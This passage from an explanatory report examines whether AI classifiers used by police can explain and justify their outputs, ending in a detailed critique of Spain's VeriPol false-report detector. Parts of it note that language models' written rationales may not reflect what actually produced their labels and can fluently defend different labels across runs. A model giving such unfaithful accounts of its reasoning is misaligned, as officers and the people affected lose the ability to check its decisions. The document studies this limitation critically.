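When the label was wrong, the reasons contained fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. Patil concludes that the reasons are related to the evidence in the text. These words also had some influence on DeepSeek-R1. On the news items, its accuracy was 85.4 per cent after random deletions, 84.8 per cent without the supporting words and 87.7 per cent without the contradicting ones.

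The way the words were sorted may explain part of the pattern more simply. According to Patil's detailed description, the method sorts words into supporting and contradicting evidence for the class that the linear classifier predicted. Suppose the classifier correctly predicts "sport", while DeepSeek-R1 answers "business" and cites "shares" and "profit". Those words count as contradicting evidence, although they support DeepSeek-R1's answer. A model that always cited words supporting its own answer would therefore produce the same asymmetry. Patil also states that the comparison does not measure faithfulness, because the weights belong to a different program.

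### Quotations from police reports

An explanation such as "I labelled this person as homeless because he told officers he sleeps in his car" contains two claims. The first is that the report includes this statement, which anyone with the report can check by searching for it. The second is that the statement caused the label. To check that, someone would have to remove or change the statement and run the model again, and even then the rest of the explanation could be wrong. Prompting the model for quotations therefore lets an officer verify that the quoted text is in the report, whether or not it caused the label.

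Relins and colleagues warned that the models' notes might not reveal the true reasoning, but they could see from the quotations that one model had treated nervous or erratic behaviour as a sign of substance misuse. They tested for bias by changing the race and sex of the person in 100 narratives, which produced 1,500 versions, and comparing the labels rather than relying on the notes. The largest average change in the probability of a flag was 5.4 percentage points, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

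The models were best at recognising narratives with no sign of a vulnerability. When GPT-4o gave a negative label all ten times, that label matched the human one in at least 98.9 per cent of cases for each of the four vulnerabilities. Unanimous positive labels matched the human label less often, in 91 per cent of cases for homelessness and 90 per cent for substance misuse.

Relins and Birks then adapted the method to 2,977 incident logs from a British force. A small language model first extracted up to two quotations that might indicate a vulnerability. If it found any, it wrote a short justification and graded the evidence as strong, moderate or weak. The researchers ran the model five times on each text because its results often differed between runs. The model can therefore write fluent justifications for different labels when it is run more than once on the same text.

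A human reviewer who checked 250 passages agreed with more than 96 per cent of the "no evidence" labels and all 57 "strong evidence" labels for mental ill health, but with only 16 of 34 "strong evidence" labels for substance misuse. Among the less certain labels, the model cited hotel stays as evidence of homelessness and hospital visits as evidence of mental ill health. The quotations made these mistakes easy to recognise. Correcting for them reduced the estimated share of incidents with signs of substance misuse from 12.8 to 5.0 per cent. Relins and Birks consider such corrected totals defensible but say nobody should trust the individual labels.

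Even accurate quotations have limits. A "no evidence" label comes with no quotations to check, and a reader cannot tell from two quotations what else in the log contradicts the label. The model in the British study also had the full text when it graded the evidence, so the grade could depend on passages it had not quoted. Giving the grading step only the quotations would prevent this, but it would also remove their context.

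The rule-based system in Rochester is also easy to check because it links its findings to sentences in the reports. A reviewer who disagrees with a finding can look up the sentence and see why the system reached it. Srbinovska and colleagues asked six reviewers about five of the reports. The system agreed with the majority on the stolen items in all five reports, but agreed on whether someone had forced entry in only two. The links between events are harder to trace to the text. Of the 102 links that put events in order, 78 per cent came from general assumptions, such as that forced entry comes before theft, rather than from words like "then" or "before" in the report. The researchers say that nobody should use the system to make decisions about individuals without human review.

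### Reading the network itself

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its internal activity. As the model processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether the text has some property, such as describing violence. They can also train another network to break the numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. To name each feature, they read the texts that activate it most strongly.

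A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the label depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers suppress or amplify the related activity in the network and see whether the label changes, much as an examiner might test the label by editing a sentence in a report. The names given to features are also human interpretations, so a feature named "deception" might respond just as strongly to fiction or apologies.

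Newer tools translate a model's internal activity directly into sentences. These are easier to read than a list of features, but researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers.

A translation of this kind is also a written explanation, so it needs the same tests as the reasons a model writes for its own labels. If it mentions suspicion about a complainant's accent, someone has to suppress the network activity that was translated into that phrase and check whether the label changes. Like integrated gradients, this test requires access to the network's internals.

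## What is the difference between explaining a prediction and justifying a conclusion?

Even an explanation that passes every test of faithfulness only describes how a program reached its output, but a detective wants to know whether a message is a threat or a report is false. Getting from the explanation to that conclusion takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

### From a highlighted phrase to a conclusion

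Suppose a tenant writes to a former landlord, "Give me my deposit back by Friday or I'm coming round." The landlord forwards the message to the police, whose classifier gives it a threat score of 0.81. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the program flags the message and highlights "coming round". An officer who treats the tenant as dangerous because of that phrase relies on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
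|---|---|
| The phrase moved the score | Running the same version of the program with the phrase reworded |
| The phrase went with the label "threat" in the training data | Counts from the training data |
| The label recorded the truth | An independent review of labelled messages, using facts the first labellers lacked |
| The association holds for the people now being judged and is not a proxy | Messages with known outcomes from the setting where the police use the program, compared across groups and circumstances |
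| The phrase bears on this case strongly enough to meet the legal standard | The rest of the conversation, other evidence and the legal definition of the offence |

A faithful explanation shows that the phrase affected the score, but it does not establish the other claims. Changing "I'm coming round" to "I'll visit you" lowers the score to 0.34, so the explanation is faithful. Both versions of the message announce the same visit, so the score depended on the phrase itself.

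That effect does not prove that the phrase was associated with threats in the training data. A linear model can divide weight almost arbitrarily between correlated words, and a neural network gives scores even to words that were not in its training data. To establish the association, someone has to count how many of the training messages containing the phrase were labelled as threats. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on 10,000 messages from domestic abuse cases, and officers had labelled 20 per cent of them as threats. The phrase occurs in 200 of the messages, and officers labelled 150 of those (75 per cent) as threats.

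Those labels record what officers thought after reading each message by itself. Suppose two trained reviewers reread the 200 messages with the surrounding conversations and find only 90 threats, or 45 per cent. Developers often have to use such labels in place of what they care about. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of health costs, which may be a poor measure of how much care patients need. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, call criminal justice data notoriously error-prone and argue that lawyers and judges can detect the errors only if they can read the model. Readable weights do help people notice an implausible rule, but a weight learned from wrong labels can look as sensible as one learned from correct labels.

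The association may also fail outside the cases that produced it. Suppose reviewers examine messages from disputes between tenants and landlords and find 4 threats among 100 messages with "coming round" and 40 among 1,000 without it. Both shares are 4 per cent, so in these disputes the phrase does not help distinguish threats from other messages. In the training data, the phrase was a proxy for an unwanted visit, because a man whom a court has ordered to stay away from his former partner rarely has an innocent reason to visit her. A tenant, however, often has an innocent reason to visit a landlord.

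Even a sound association describes a group of messages, not the particular message an officer is reading. If the 45 per cent figure had also held for tenants, more than half of the messages with the phrase would still have been harmless. A rate of 45 per cent might justify reading the whole conversation or questioning the tenant, but it could not justify a conviction. The conversation might show, for example, that the landlord had offered to hand over the money in person and the tenant was only planning to collect it.

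Huang and Grote give a medical example of a program that could be right about 95 per cent of patients and still be wrong about one. A hospital's program predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes too much iron. To contest the prediction, he has to know why the program links his diet to fatigue and why that link does not apply to him.

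Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean the argument for using a model at all, and they put the burden of making that argument on developers and authorities. Contesting a single decision is a separate matter, and the person affected has to find the error. A criminal trial is stricter because the prosecution must also prove its case against the individual defendant.

### Three accounts of justification

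Philosophers distinguish between the reasons that move someone to act and the reasons that make the act right. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, call these motivating and normative reasons. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the blood service will test it. Wanting a test explains his donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for one without putting anyone else at risk.

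A faithful list of features resembles a motivating reason because it identifies what produced the output, although a program has no motives. Babic and colleagues doubt that LIME, SHAP and similar methods can identify even that, since these methods only approximate the model. They think justifying a conclusion requires moral reasoning about who benefits, who is harmed and whether the process was fair, and that people rather than machines should do this reasoning.

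In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) reaches a similar position using a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery covers how someone arrived at an idea, and the context of justification covers the reasons for accepting it. A scientist may get a hypothesis from a dream but still needs experiments to support it. Likewise, a judge's intuitions and biases belong to discovery, while the legal reasons in the judgment belong to justification. Górski expects a justification to set out the facts and the relevant legal provisions and connect them with a logical argument.

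Górski writes mainly about credit scoring but compares a bank that uses a score with a court that hears an expert. An expert's opinion does not bind a Polish court, and the court cannot justify its judgment merely by noting that an expert decided the question. By the same reasoning, a police file needs more than a statement that a classifier rated a message as a threat. Highlighting the words behind the rating may not help much. Górski describes research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of highlighted passages, because they were used to facts, arguments and evidence.

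Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, define justification by its effect on its recipient. An explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives reasons the recipient can accept as legitimate. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement through discussion, and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who judged arguments by how well they win an audience's reasoned agreement. A justification can appeal to technical soundness, to legal or social norms, or to values the recipient shares, or it can develop through an open exchange of arguments.

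A justification that satisfies the authority may not persuade the person receiving it. France's education ministry presents Parcoursup, its university admissions system, as technically sound and lawful. Tajouri and colleagues report that rejected applicants object because they believe a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, and that they mostly do not dispute the system's legality.

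Acceptance is a poor test in criminal law, however, because a guilty person may reject a sound conviction, and a suspect may accept an unsound one out of fear. Tajouri and colleagues also recognise that an authority can choose reasons because people will find them appealing. In their example, a company rejects applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when the address serves as a proxy for excluding poorer or minority applicants. Górski's account suits courts better because it requires facts and legal arguments that others can check. An open exchange of arguments still matters, since the tenant may be the only person who can explain what "coming round" meant.

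### Is a reliable program enough?

Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that nobody can explain, provided that it is reliable and justifiable. They compare it with paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding a system does not always create trust, either. In their imagined example, a simple and otherwise fair system for allocating organs lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car, and anyone who understood this would trust the system less.

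This argument does not excuse police or courts from giving reasons. Babic and colleagues list automated legal judgments among the decisions that probably need a justification. They also see the prosecution's burden of proof as a check on power, because it forces the state to make claims that others can challenge. A claim that rests on an unexplained score is harder to challenge.

The comparison with medicine is weak in such cases. A clinical trial shows how a drug works across many patients, and a patient whose pain continues can stop taking it, but a court has to decide one person's case correctly. The police may also never learn whether a flagged message was a real threat, so the program's mistakes can go unnoticed for years.

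Reliability can be hard to judge without access to the program. Garrett and Rudin describe software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse DNA mixtures. A federal judge ordered the disclosure of its source code, concerns about its accuracy came to light, and the software went out of use. In 2019, a New York trial judge cited estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion was above 50 per cent for mixtures from four or more people.

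Other courts have refused such access, including a Pennsylvania appeals court that rejected a defence request for independent scientists to review similar software. It reasoned that the software's maker could not market a program that was available for free. Garrett and Rudin would make the government justify any use of AI that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot fully understand. The New York case is good evidence for letting independent experts examine a program, but it does not show that a list of influential features would have revealed the same faults.

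Babic and colleagues also compare justification with an appeal, in which a judge examines the trial judge's stated reasons and not what actually led to the decision. In a footnote, they allow an exception if the trial judge took a bribe. This exception weakens their case considerably, because a bribe taints a judgment however good the stated reasons are, and nobody can discover the bribe by reading them. The same is true if a sender's ethnicity raised a threat score, so someone has to investigate what caused the score. Similarly, people could object to the red sports car rule only once they knew about it.

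Trusting a program without an explanation is therefore defensible if the program is well tested and only decides which messages an officer reads first, and the case against the sender rests on other evidence that the sender can see and answer. But if the score itself counts against the sender, it needs an explanation, and the tenant must be able to ask what raised the score and how often the program is wrong about tenants.

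### The comparison with human judges

Brożek and colleagues deny that justification is a special problem for software. They cite research suggesting that people make most decisions unconsciously and use reasoning mainly to defend them afterward. They argue that if the law accepts reasons a judge constructs after deciding, it can accept such reasons for a program's decision too. They propose a two-part system. One part learns from past cases and suggests a decision, and the other uses formal logic to search for a legal justification. If the search fails, the system rejects or modifies the suggestion.

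*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* makes the related argument that people may hold software to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness", which Peters (2022) reviews in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then showed them the other photograph as if they had chosen it. Most did not notice, and they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

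Peters replies that giving reasons changes how people act later. When participants in a follow-up study chose between the same faces again, they kept picking the one they had defended. People commit themselves to the reasons they give, partly because others criticise them for inconsistency. Explaining a program's prediction does not change the program in this way. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity. A judge who cites age will feel pressure to decide by age in future, but the program's explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it.

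This reply does little for someone the judge has already sentenced for another, unstated reason. The experiments also show that people become attached to reasons they invented, which makes them more consistent but not more honest about the original choice. Peters knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

Opposing lawyers raise arguments that a judge might prefer to ignore, and an appeal court can reject the judge's reasons, so courts do not rely on the judge's self-knowledge. The system that Brożek and colleagues propose has no opponent to challenge its reasons. Its second part could defend whichever label the first part gave the tenant's message, citing the deadline and the announced visit if the label was "threat", or the unpaid deposit if it was "harmless". A search that starts from a conclusion will often find some support for it, so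 finding support is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

A rationale can also fit the known facts without justifying the decision. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports an example Babic gave at a 2022 conference, in which a court clerk says a judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. Brożek and colleagues are right that reasons written after a decision can justify it. But those reasons must be true and legally sufficient, and the person affected must have had a chance to answer them.

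### Defeating a conclusion and supporting one

A conclusion that rests on a score needs all five claims in the table, so it loses that support if any one of them is false. Feature explanations are therefore more useful for challenging conclusions than for establishing them. For example, an explanation that cannot show that a message is a threat can still show that the message's score is no reason to think so.

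Suppose the program had highlighted "Sent from my phone" at the bottom of the tenant's message, and the score had fallen to 0.30 without that line. The officer should disregard the score, because using a phone has nothing to do with making a threat. If the program had highlighted the sender's Arabic name, the officer should disregard the score even if such names had predicted the label in the training data, because the police may not treat people as more dangerous for their ethnicity.

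Neither discovery would show that the message was harmless. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater because it removes a reason for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. If the tenant had also told a friend about a plan to attack the landlord, the police could still act on the friend's statement.

Huang and Grote distinguish between information strong enough to trigger a review and information strong enough to overturn a decision. They argue that one counterfactual can be enough for a review if it changes only a feature that the decision-maker is not allowed to use. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, but also if he had been white. Even if the extra year is the smaller change, Kenji can demand a review because of the effect of race.

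Such a challenge works only if the explanation is faithful and the feature really is irrelevant or forbidden. The explanation cannot establish the second condition. Authorship attribution, for example, often relies on the frequency of words like "the", even though this looks like a foolish basis for identifying an author.

Huang and Grote discuss the real case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled service jobs because of poor results on personality tests. Knowing that better results would have earned him an interview was not enough to prove discrimination. He also needed to show that his illness had lowered his results and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from past jobs helped him show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant with the same results and the same explanation might not have had such reports.

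A program may discriminate even if the explanation of its decision mentions nothing objectionable, because the discrimination may appear only when several characteristics change together. Suppose a program rejects a woman who is not white. It might still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Tests that change one characteristic at a time would miss this. If each of n characteristics has one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

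Testing every combination would still miss a proxy that nobody suspected. The phrase "coming round" looked like a sensible reason for concern until someone examined messages from tenants. Errors in the record can also go undetected, as when the credit notice gave the applicant no reason to check a wrong entry. Huang and Grote propose letting people check their own records directly. The police can likewise let a sender check that the program scored the message as the sender wrote it.

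Authorities can also choose the least embarrassing of several true explanations. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting the person affected decide which changes to test, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the program. The tenant's lawyer could ask for the score with "I'll visit you" in place of the original phrase, or with a different name. Huang and Grote accept that case workers cost money and that authorities may have to limit the number of tests to protect private data.

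They developed this proposal for fully automated decisions. If an officer makes the final decision, the tenant may prove that the score was worthless and still lose, because the officer had other grounds. So the tenant also needs to know what the officer concluded from the score and whether the officer would have decided the same way without it.

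## What did readable weights show, and fail to show, in Spain's false-report detector?

Spain's National Police used a program called VeriPol, developed by three academics and a police officer, to estimate whether a robbery report was false. Unlike most police classifiers, VeriPol has been documented in enough detail for outsiders to check each step from a highlighted word to a conclusion about a person. In *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018) described its design and errors and published about 130 weights, which they interpreted as a guide to how people lie to the police.

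### How the developers built it

The developers started with 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which 588 were false and 534 true. An officer with long interrogation experience spent two years reviewing and labelling them, and left out many that were hard to classify. The program received only the complainant's statement, without personal details or other evidence.

Software first reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "grabbed" and "grabbing" counted as the same word. It also deleted the names of provinces and regions. Some police departments exposed far more false reports than others, and experts attributed this to the officers' skill and priorities, not to the honesty of local people. If the names had been kept, the program could have learned to classify reports as false because they came from places where the police were good at detecting false reports.

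The features were the remaining lemmas, the number of sentences and words, and counts of grammatical categories such as negations and articles. Each came in four versions: a simple count, its logarithm, its share of the text, and a yes-or-no record of whether it occurred at all. After dropping lemmas found in 1 per cent of reports or fewer, the developers used two kinds of logistic regression in turn. Both look for weights w that fit the labels, but each adds a different penalty, whose strength λ the developers chose by trying 100 values:

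LASSO: prediction error + λ × Σ|wⱼ|

Ridge: prediction error + λ × Σwⱼ²

The developers used LASSO to select features, then ridge regression to set the final weights. LASSO's penalty falls by the same amount for each unit a weight shrinks, however small the weight already is, so weights that contribute little end up at exactly zero. Ridge regression keeps the remaining weights small without removing any more features.

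The researchers also tried three other methods with the same features. Ridge regression was right 91.5 per cent of the time, and a support vector machine, which is much harder to interpret, was right 90.3 per cent of the time. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but it shows that the readable model was no less accurate, as Rudin would have predicted. The researchers chose ridge regression partly because people could interpret its weights.

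### Was the test fair?

The 91.5 per cent figure comes from leave-one-out testing. The developers trained the model on 1,121 reports, used it to classify the remaining one, and repeated this until every report had been left out once. The model correctly classified 545 of the 588 false reports, a sensitivity of 92.7 per cent, and 482 of the 534 true ones, a specificity of 90.3 per cent.

Such a test is fair only if the report left out has no influence on the model, including on the choice of features. Among thousands of candidate words, some will occur mostly in false reports by chance. If LASSO selects features using all 1,122 labels, it keeps some of these words partly because of the report the model will later classify, which makes the model look more accurate than it would be on new reports.

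The paper doesn't make clear whether this happened. It describes testing the methods "combined with the feature selection procedure", which suggests the selection was part of each test. But the settings it gives for two of the other methods both imply exactly 160 selected features, and the number would probably have varied if the developers had repeated the selection 1,122 times. Anyone with the data could check by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, which should give an accuracy of about 50 per cent unless the test leaks information, in which case it would be higher.

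The same method beat the best earlier results on ten collections of honest and deceptive texts. On 800 hotel reviews, for example, it reached 97.5 per cent, up from 89.8 per cent. Such gains could come from a better method or from a leak.

The developers also asked two police experts to classify 659 of the reports from the text alone. The experts were right 76 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for VeriPol. One expert called most reports false, and so recognised 97 per cent of the false ones but only 39 per cent of the true ones. This is good evidence that experienced officers cannot reliably spot a false report by reading it. It does not show that VeriPol is better than an investigation, in which officers can question the complainant and look for camera footage.

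### What the words meant

A positive weight raises the probability that a report is false, and a negative one lowers it. The table shows some of the published weights, which the developers translated from Spanish.

| Word | Weight | How VeriPol measures it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | +0.48 | Present or absent | Not explained |
| lawyer | +0.43 | Present or absent | Not explained |
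| insurance | +0.19 | Present or absent | Claims for stolen property |
| helmet | +26.93 | Share of the text | An attacker in a motorcycle helmet |
| disregard | +29.91 | Share of the text | A standard legal warning |
| Grand | −0.37 | Number of occurrences | The Samsung Galaxy Grand, a phone |
| doubt | −50.20 | Share of the text | The phrase "without any doubt" |
| Chinese | −52.58 | Share of the text | Not explained |

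These weights are easy to misread because they are on different scales. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues warned that weights of different types are not comparable. Civio later published a selection of them and explained that a higher value means a greater influence, which would make "helmet" 56 times as influential as "day". But in a report with 200 counted words, a single "helmet" has a share of 1/200 and adds only 0.13 to the total, while "day" adds 0.48.

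The word "disregard" comes from a warning in every report about the consequences of making a statement in disregard of the truth, though it could be mistaken for a comment on the complainant's attitude. Its share of the text therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the report. It adds 0.15 to the total of a report with 200 counted words and 0.04 to that of one with 800. The word thus serves as a measure of how short a report is, and false reports in the training data tended to be shorter. If the police had removed the warning from their forms, every score would have fallen even if the complainants' accounts had stayed the same.

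"Doubt" expresses certainty here, because it occurs in the phrase "without any doubt". An explanation that highlighted either word would be faithful, because both affect the score, but a detective who relied on the everyday meaning would misunderstand why they do.

The word "insurance" is at most weak evidence of a lie. The developers thought it pointed to people who invent a robbery in order to claim for a phone, but an honest victim with an insured phone has the same reason to mention the policy. The developers offered no explanation for "lawyer". Officers who already doubted a complainant may have mentioned the right to a lawyer and written this down, in which case the word would reflect the officer's suspicion. Checking this would require the original reports.

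"Chinese" is the most troubling word on the list. It has a second weight of −0.37 for occurring at all, so in a report with 200 counted words, one mention lowers the total by 0.63. That would reduce a 50 per cent probability of falsehood to 35 per cent. The word might describe the victim, the robber or a shop, and it might have occurred in as few as 12 of the 1,122 reports. Another word that lowers the score can mean "brunette" or "dark-skinned". The developers interpreted it as one of many details that honest victims give about their attackers. Whatever the reason for these weights, the program rated some reports as less likely to be false because they contained a word for someone's origin or appearance.

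The developers misread their own model in two ways. They correctly noted that "Grand" points to a true report, but their discussion then lists it twice among the signs of a false one, alongside "iPhone" and "Apple". That reading fitted their theory that liars claim to have lost expensive phones. They also wrote that the model treats reports as true by default because its intercept, the total before any features count, is 0.1513. They seem to have taken this for a probability. The logistic formula converts it to a probability of 0.54, which leans slightly towards false. Neither mistake affected the scores, but both show how easily a reader can interpret a number to fit a story.

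People outside the project had even less information. The English list gives "to start" as a sign of both true and false reports, presumably because two Spanish verbs have the same translation. Civio asked the developers for the original words but did not receive them. One officer told AlgorithmWatch that a report might pass as true just because it mentioned a pocketknife, but the published weights include no such word.

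### What the labels recorded

*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a critique by a team of lawyers, statisticians and mathematicians in Valencia, notes that the reports labelled true and those labelled false all came from closed cases. There was proof that the false reports were false, usually the complainant's own admission, and evidence that the robberies in the true reports had happened.

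This makes individual labels more trustworthy but the collection less representative. More than 81 per cent of the robbery cases registered in Spain in 2015 remained unsolved, and a real robbery that left no evidence could not have been among the true reports. Many of the words that point to truth describe details the police need to solve a case, including "plate" (a vehicle's number plate), "beard", "neighbour", "friend", "doctor" and words for the arrival of the police. "Behind", "back" and "helmet", which point to falsehood, describe robberies in which the victim could not see the attacker.

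VeriPol may therefore have learned partly to tell solvable robberies from unsolvable ones. A woman whom a helmeted rider robbed from behind would get a high false-report score because she couldn't describe him. The developers instead argue that people who really were robbed can give more detail, citing earlier research in which honest hotel reviews contained more concrete and spatial language than fake ones. Both explanations fit the weights. Testing them would require reports with few leads that other evidence, such as camera footage, later proved true.

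The false reports were also a biased sample, because they came from people the police had caught. The program therefore had no examples from liars good enough to fool an experienced officer, and Martínez Garay's team doubt that it could recognise such liars.

Officers write the reports that VeriPol analyses, summarising the complainant's story in their own words and beginning most sentences with "that". "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says," an officer told AlgorithmWatch. Short sentences and frequent negations, both signs of falsehood in VeriPol, may therefore reflect an officer's habits or a busy shift. An officer who doubts a story might also ask fewer questions and write less, and the resulting high score would reflect the officer's doubt.

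Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues knew that officers wrote the texts, and gave this as one reason for not comparing their grammatical findings with a study of texts that liars had written themselves. Police managers told Martínez Garay's team that they also knew of the problem, and that it was one reason the score was never binding. The team were not reassured, because a percentage on the screen can influence an officer who is free to ignore it.

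Officers also translated statements from other languages into Spanish before VeriPol processed them. A tourist or recent immigrant who speaks through an interpreter may well end up with a shorter, vaguer report. There is no evidence that VeriPol discriminated by age, education, region or command of Spanish, but Martínez Garay's team found no sign that anyone had checked whether error rates differed between these groups.

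### How often a flag would be right

Even if the weights, labels and error rates were all sound, the reliability of a flag would still depend on the base rate. If b is the share of all reports that are false, then

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × b / [ sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b) ]

VeriPol's sensitivity was 0.927 and its specificity 0.903, with a threshold of 0.5. The table applies the formula to 10,000 reports.

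| Share of reports that are false | Reports flagged | False reports among them | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4%, as in the training data | 5,321 | 4,857 | 91% |
| 3.98%, the share proved false in Spain in 2015 | 1,304 | 369 | 28% |
| 57.68%, the share in one police department | 5,758 | 5,346 | 93% |

If 3.98 per cent of robbery reports were false, almost three quarters of the people VeriPol flagged would be real victims. A 28 per cent chance that a complainant is lying might justify a polite second interview, but not treating them as a suspect.

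The developers believed that the true share of false reports was much higher than 3.98 per cent, since the police can't prove every case. They suggested a rough estimate of 57 per cent for the whole country. They based it on the department that was best at exposing false reports, with 154 proven in 2015, and assumed that people elsewhere lie equally often. They had deleted place names from the reports because of the same assumption.

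The developers were right that 3.98 per cent is too low if any false report goes undetected, but 57.68 per cent is a poor estimate for Spain. It is the highest figure from many departments, so it is likely to be unusual, and it rests on only about 267 reports. The developers also stressed how many robberies remain unsolved, but Martínez Garay's team reply that street robberies are hard to solve because they happen quickly and the attacker is usually a stranger. The true share of false reports could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, so an officer could not have known whether a flag was usually right or wrong.

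### The pilot in Murcia and Málaga

In June 2017, the developers tested VeriPol for a week in each of two cities, covering ten police departments. Two experts went to each city to install the program, train local officers and supervise the work. VeriPol scored all new robbery reports and every robbery case from 2017 that was still open. Officers then questioned people whose reports scored high, and closed a case as false only if the complainant confessed. According to the paper, 83.54 per cent of those questioned confessed.

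Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues consider the share of confessions a lower bound on how often the flags were right, because some liars probably did not confess. That follows only if nobody confessed falsely and the people questioned were typical of everyone flagged. Their own survey of earlier research cites work on false confessions, and a real victim with little hope of recovering a stolen phone might confess just to end the interview. The researchers also don't report how many people VeriPol flagged. If officers questioned only those with the highest scores or the weakest stories, the share of confessions would overstate the reliability of the other flags.

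With the published error rates, 83.5 per cent of flags would be right if about 35 per cent of all the reports were false. A backlog of unsolved cases could contain that many false reports, but selective questioning or some false confessions would also explain the 83.5 per cent figure.

The paper's counts are inconsistent. Its text gives 25 closed cases in Murcia and 39 in Málaga, while its table gives 31 and 49. Murcia's success rate of 81.58 per cent fits 31 confessions from 38 people, and Málaga's 84.78 per cent fits 39 from 46. The overall rate would then be about 83 per cent, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the main result.

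The pilot's lack of a control group matters much more. The developers compared the pilot with an average June from 2008 to 2016, when police in the two cities together closed about 15 false reports. But in the pilot, officers worked through more than five months of open cases with help from visiting experts. They might have obtained as many confessions by choosing cases without the program. The developers could have tested this by including some people whose reports had low scores, without telling the interviewers which people those were.

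Without such a comparison, police could confirm a flag only through the questioning that followed it. A false report with a low score led to no interview and so to no confession, so the pilot could not show how many false reports VeriPol missed. At least 64 people confessed in two weeks, which is decent evidence that many false reports had gone undetected but much less evidence that VeriPol was good at finding them.

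Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* (2018) announced the tool's national launch and put its accuracy at over 80 per cent, without mentioning these doubts. If that figure came from the pilot, it was the share of questioned people who confessed, not the tool's accuracy.

### From national launch to abandonment

In daily use, an investigator could choose to run VeriPol by pressing a button in the police computer system, without depending on the officer who had taken the statement, and would get a percentage. The model was readable, but its weights were in a scientific journal, so the investigator did not necessarily see which words had raised the score. The weights in use may also have changed, because the police added about a thousand new reports during the first year.

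Police had no protocol for when to use VeriPol or what to do with a high score. Martínez Garay's team learned that trainers had taught 670 officers, who were supposed to teach their colleagues. The course mainly covered how to question a complainant who might be lying or might be a real victim. AlgorithmWatch heard that officers also learned to write reports to suit the software, which would have made new reports less like those from 2015. Two years after VeriPol's launch, police in Vigo had not used it because nobody had installed it or trained the staff.

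By October 2020, officers had run the detector on about 84,000 complaints, including some about pickpocketing, according to AlgorithmWatch. Using it on pickpocketing complaints is questionable because it learned from robbery reports, and pickpocketing victims usually have no attacker or struggle to describe.

A source at the interior ministry told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. This is hard to reconcile with the published error rates, because a program that wrongly flags 9.7 per cent of true reports would flag almost one in ten even if nobody lied. The police may have used a higher threshold, or the source may have meant confirmed cases. In 2019, officers ran VeriPol on 49,702 complaints, and 2,338 of these, also about one in 20, led to a case for inventing a crime.

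Martínez Garay's team argue that, given such figures, either far fewer than 57 per cent of reports are false or VeriPol misses most of the false ones. A third possibility is that officers ignored many of the flags. The police recorded a report as false only after the complainant admitted it was false, so a correct flag that nobody followed up would not appear in the statistics.

The national totals are still disappointing compared with the pilot. The National Police recorded 1,306 false reports of violent robbery in 2018 and 1,212 in 2019, VeriPol's first full year. In the pilot, ten departments had found at least 64 in two weeks, so regular use across the country should have produced a clear rise unless the program also deterred people from lying.

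The police suggested that the detector deterred people from filing false reports, and in early 2019 a police commander said that the share of reports exposed as false had fallen by 40 per cent. By this reasoning, both the rise in detected lies during the pilot and the later fall counted as successes. Martínez Garay's team give other reasons for the fall. Convictions for inventing a crime had dropped from 3,031 in 2015 to 2,388 in 2017, before the launch. Since a reform in 2015, the police have generally not sent a judge reports that lack a known suspect. The Supreme Court has ruled since 2018 that inventing a robbery by an unknown person is usually not punishable, because it does not start court proceedings. Officers therefore have less reason to record such reports as false.

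Use of the program fell to 3,762 complaints in the first ten months of 2022. Its developers had given the police the program for free but wanted payment for monitoring and updating it, and the two sides had not yet signed an agreement. Police managers admitted they didn't want to encourage its use in the meantime because the objects that robbers steal change over time. Several of the published weights were for particular phone brands and models.

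The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The ministry explained that the tool had no validity in judicial proceedings. That is an odd reason to drop a tool meant only to help investigators decide whom to question again, and it does not show whether the scores were accurate. Civio notes that the EU had published the AI Act three months earlier. The English edition of the Valencia critique, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024), had appeared in late September. Either may have influenced the decision, though the ministry did not mention them.

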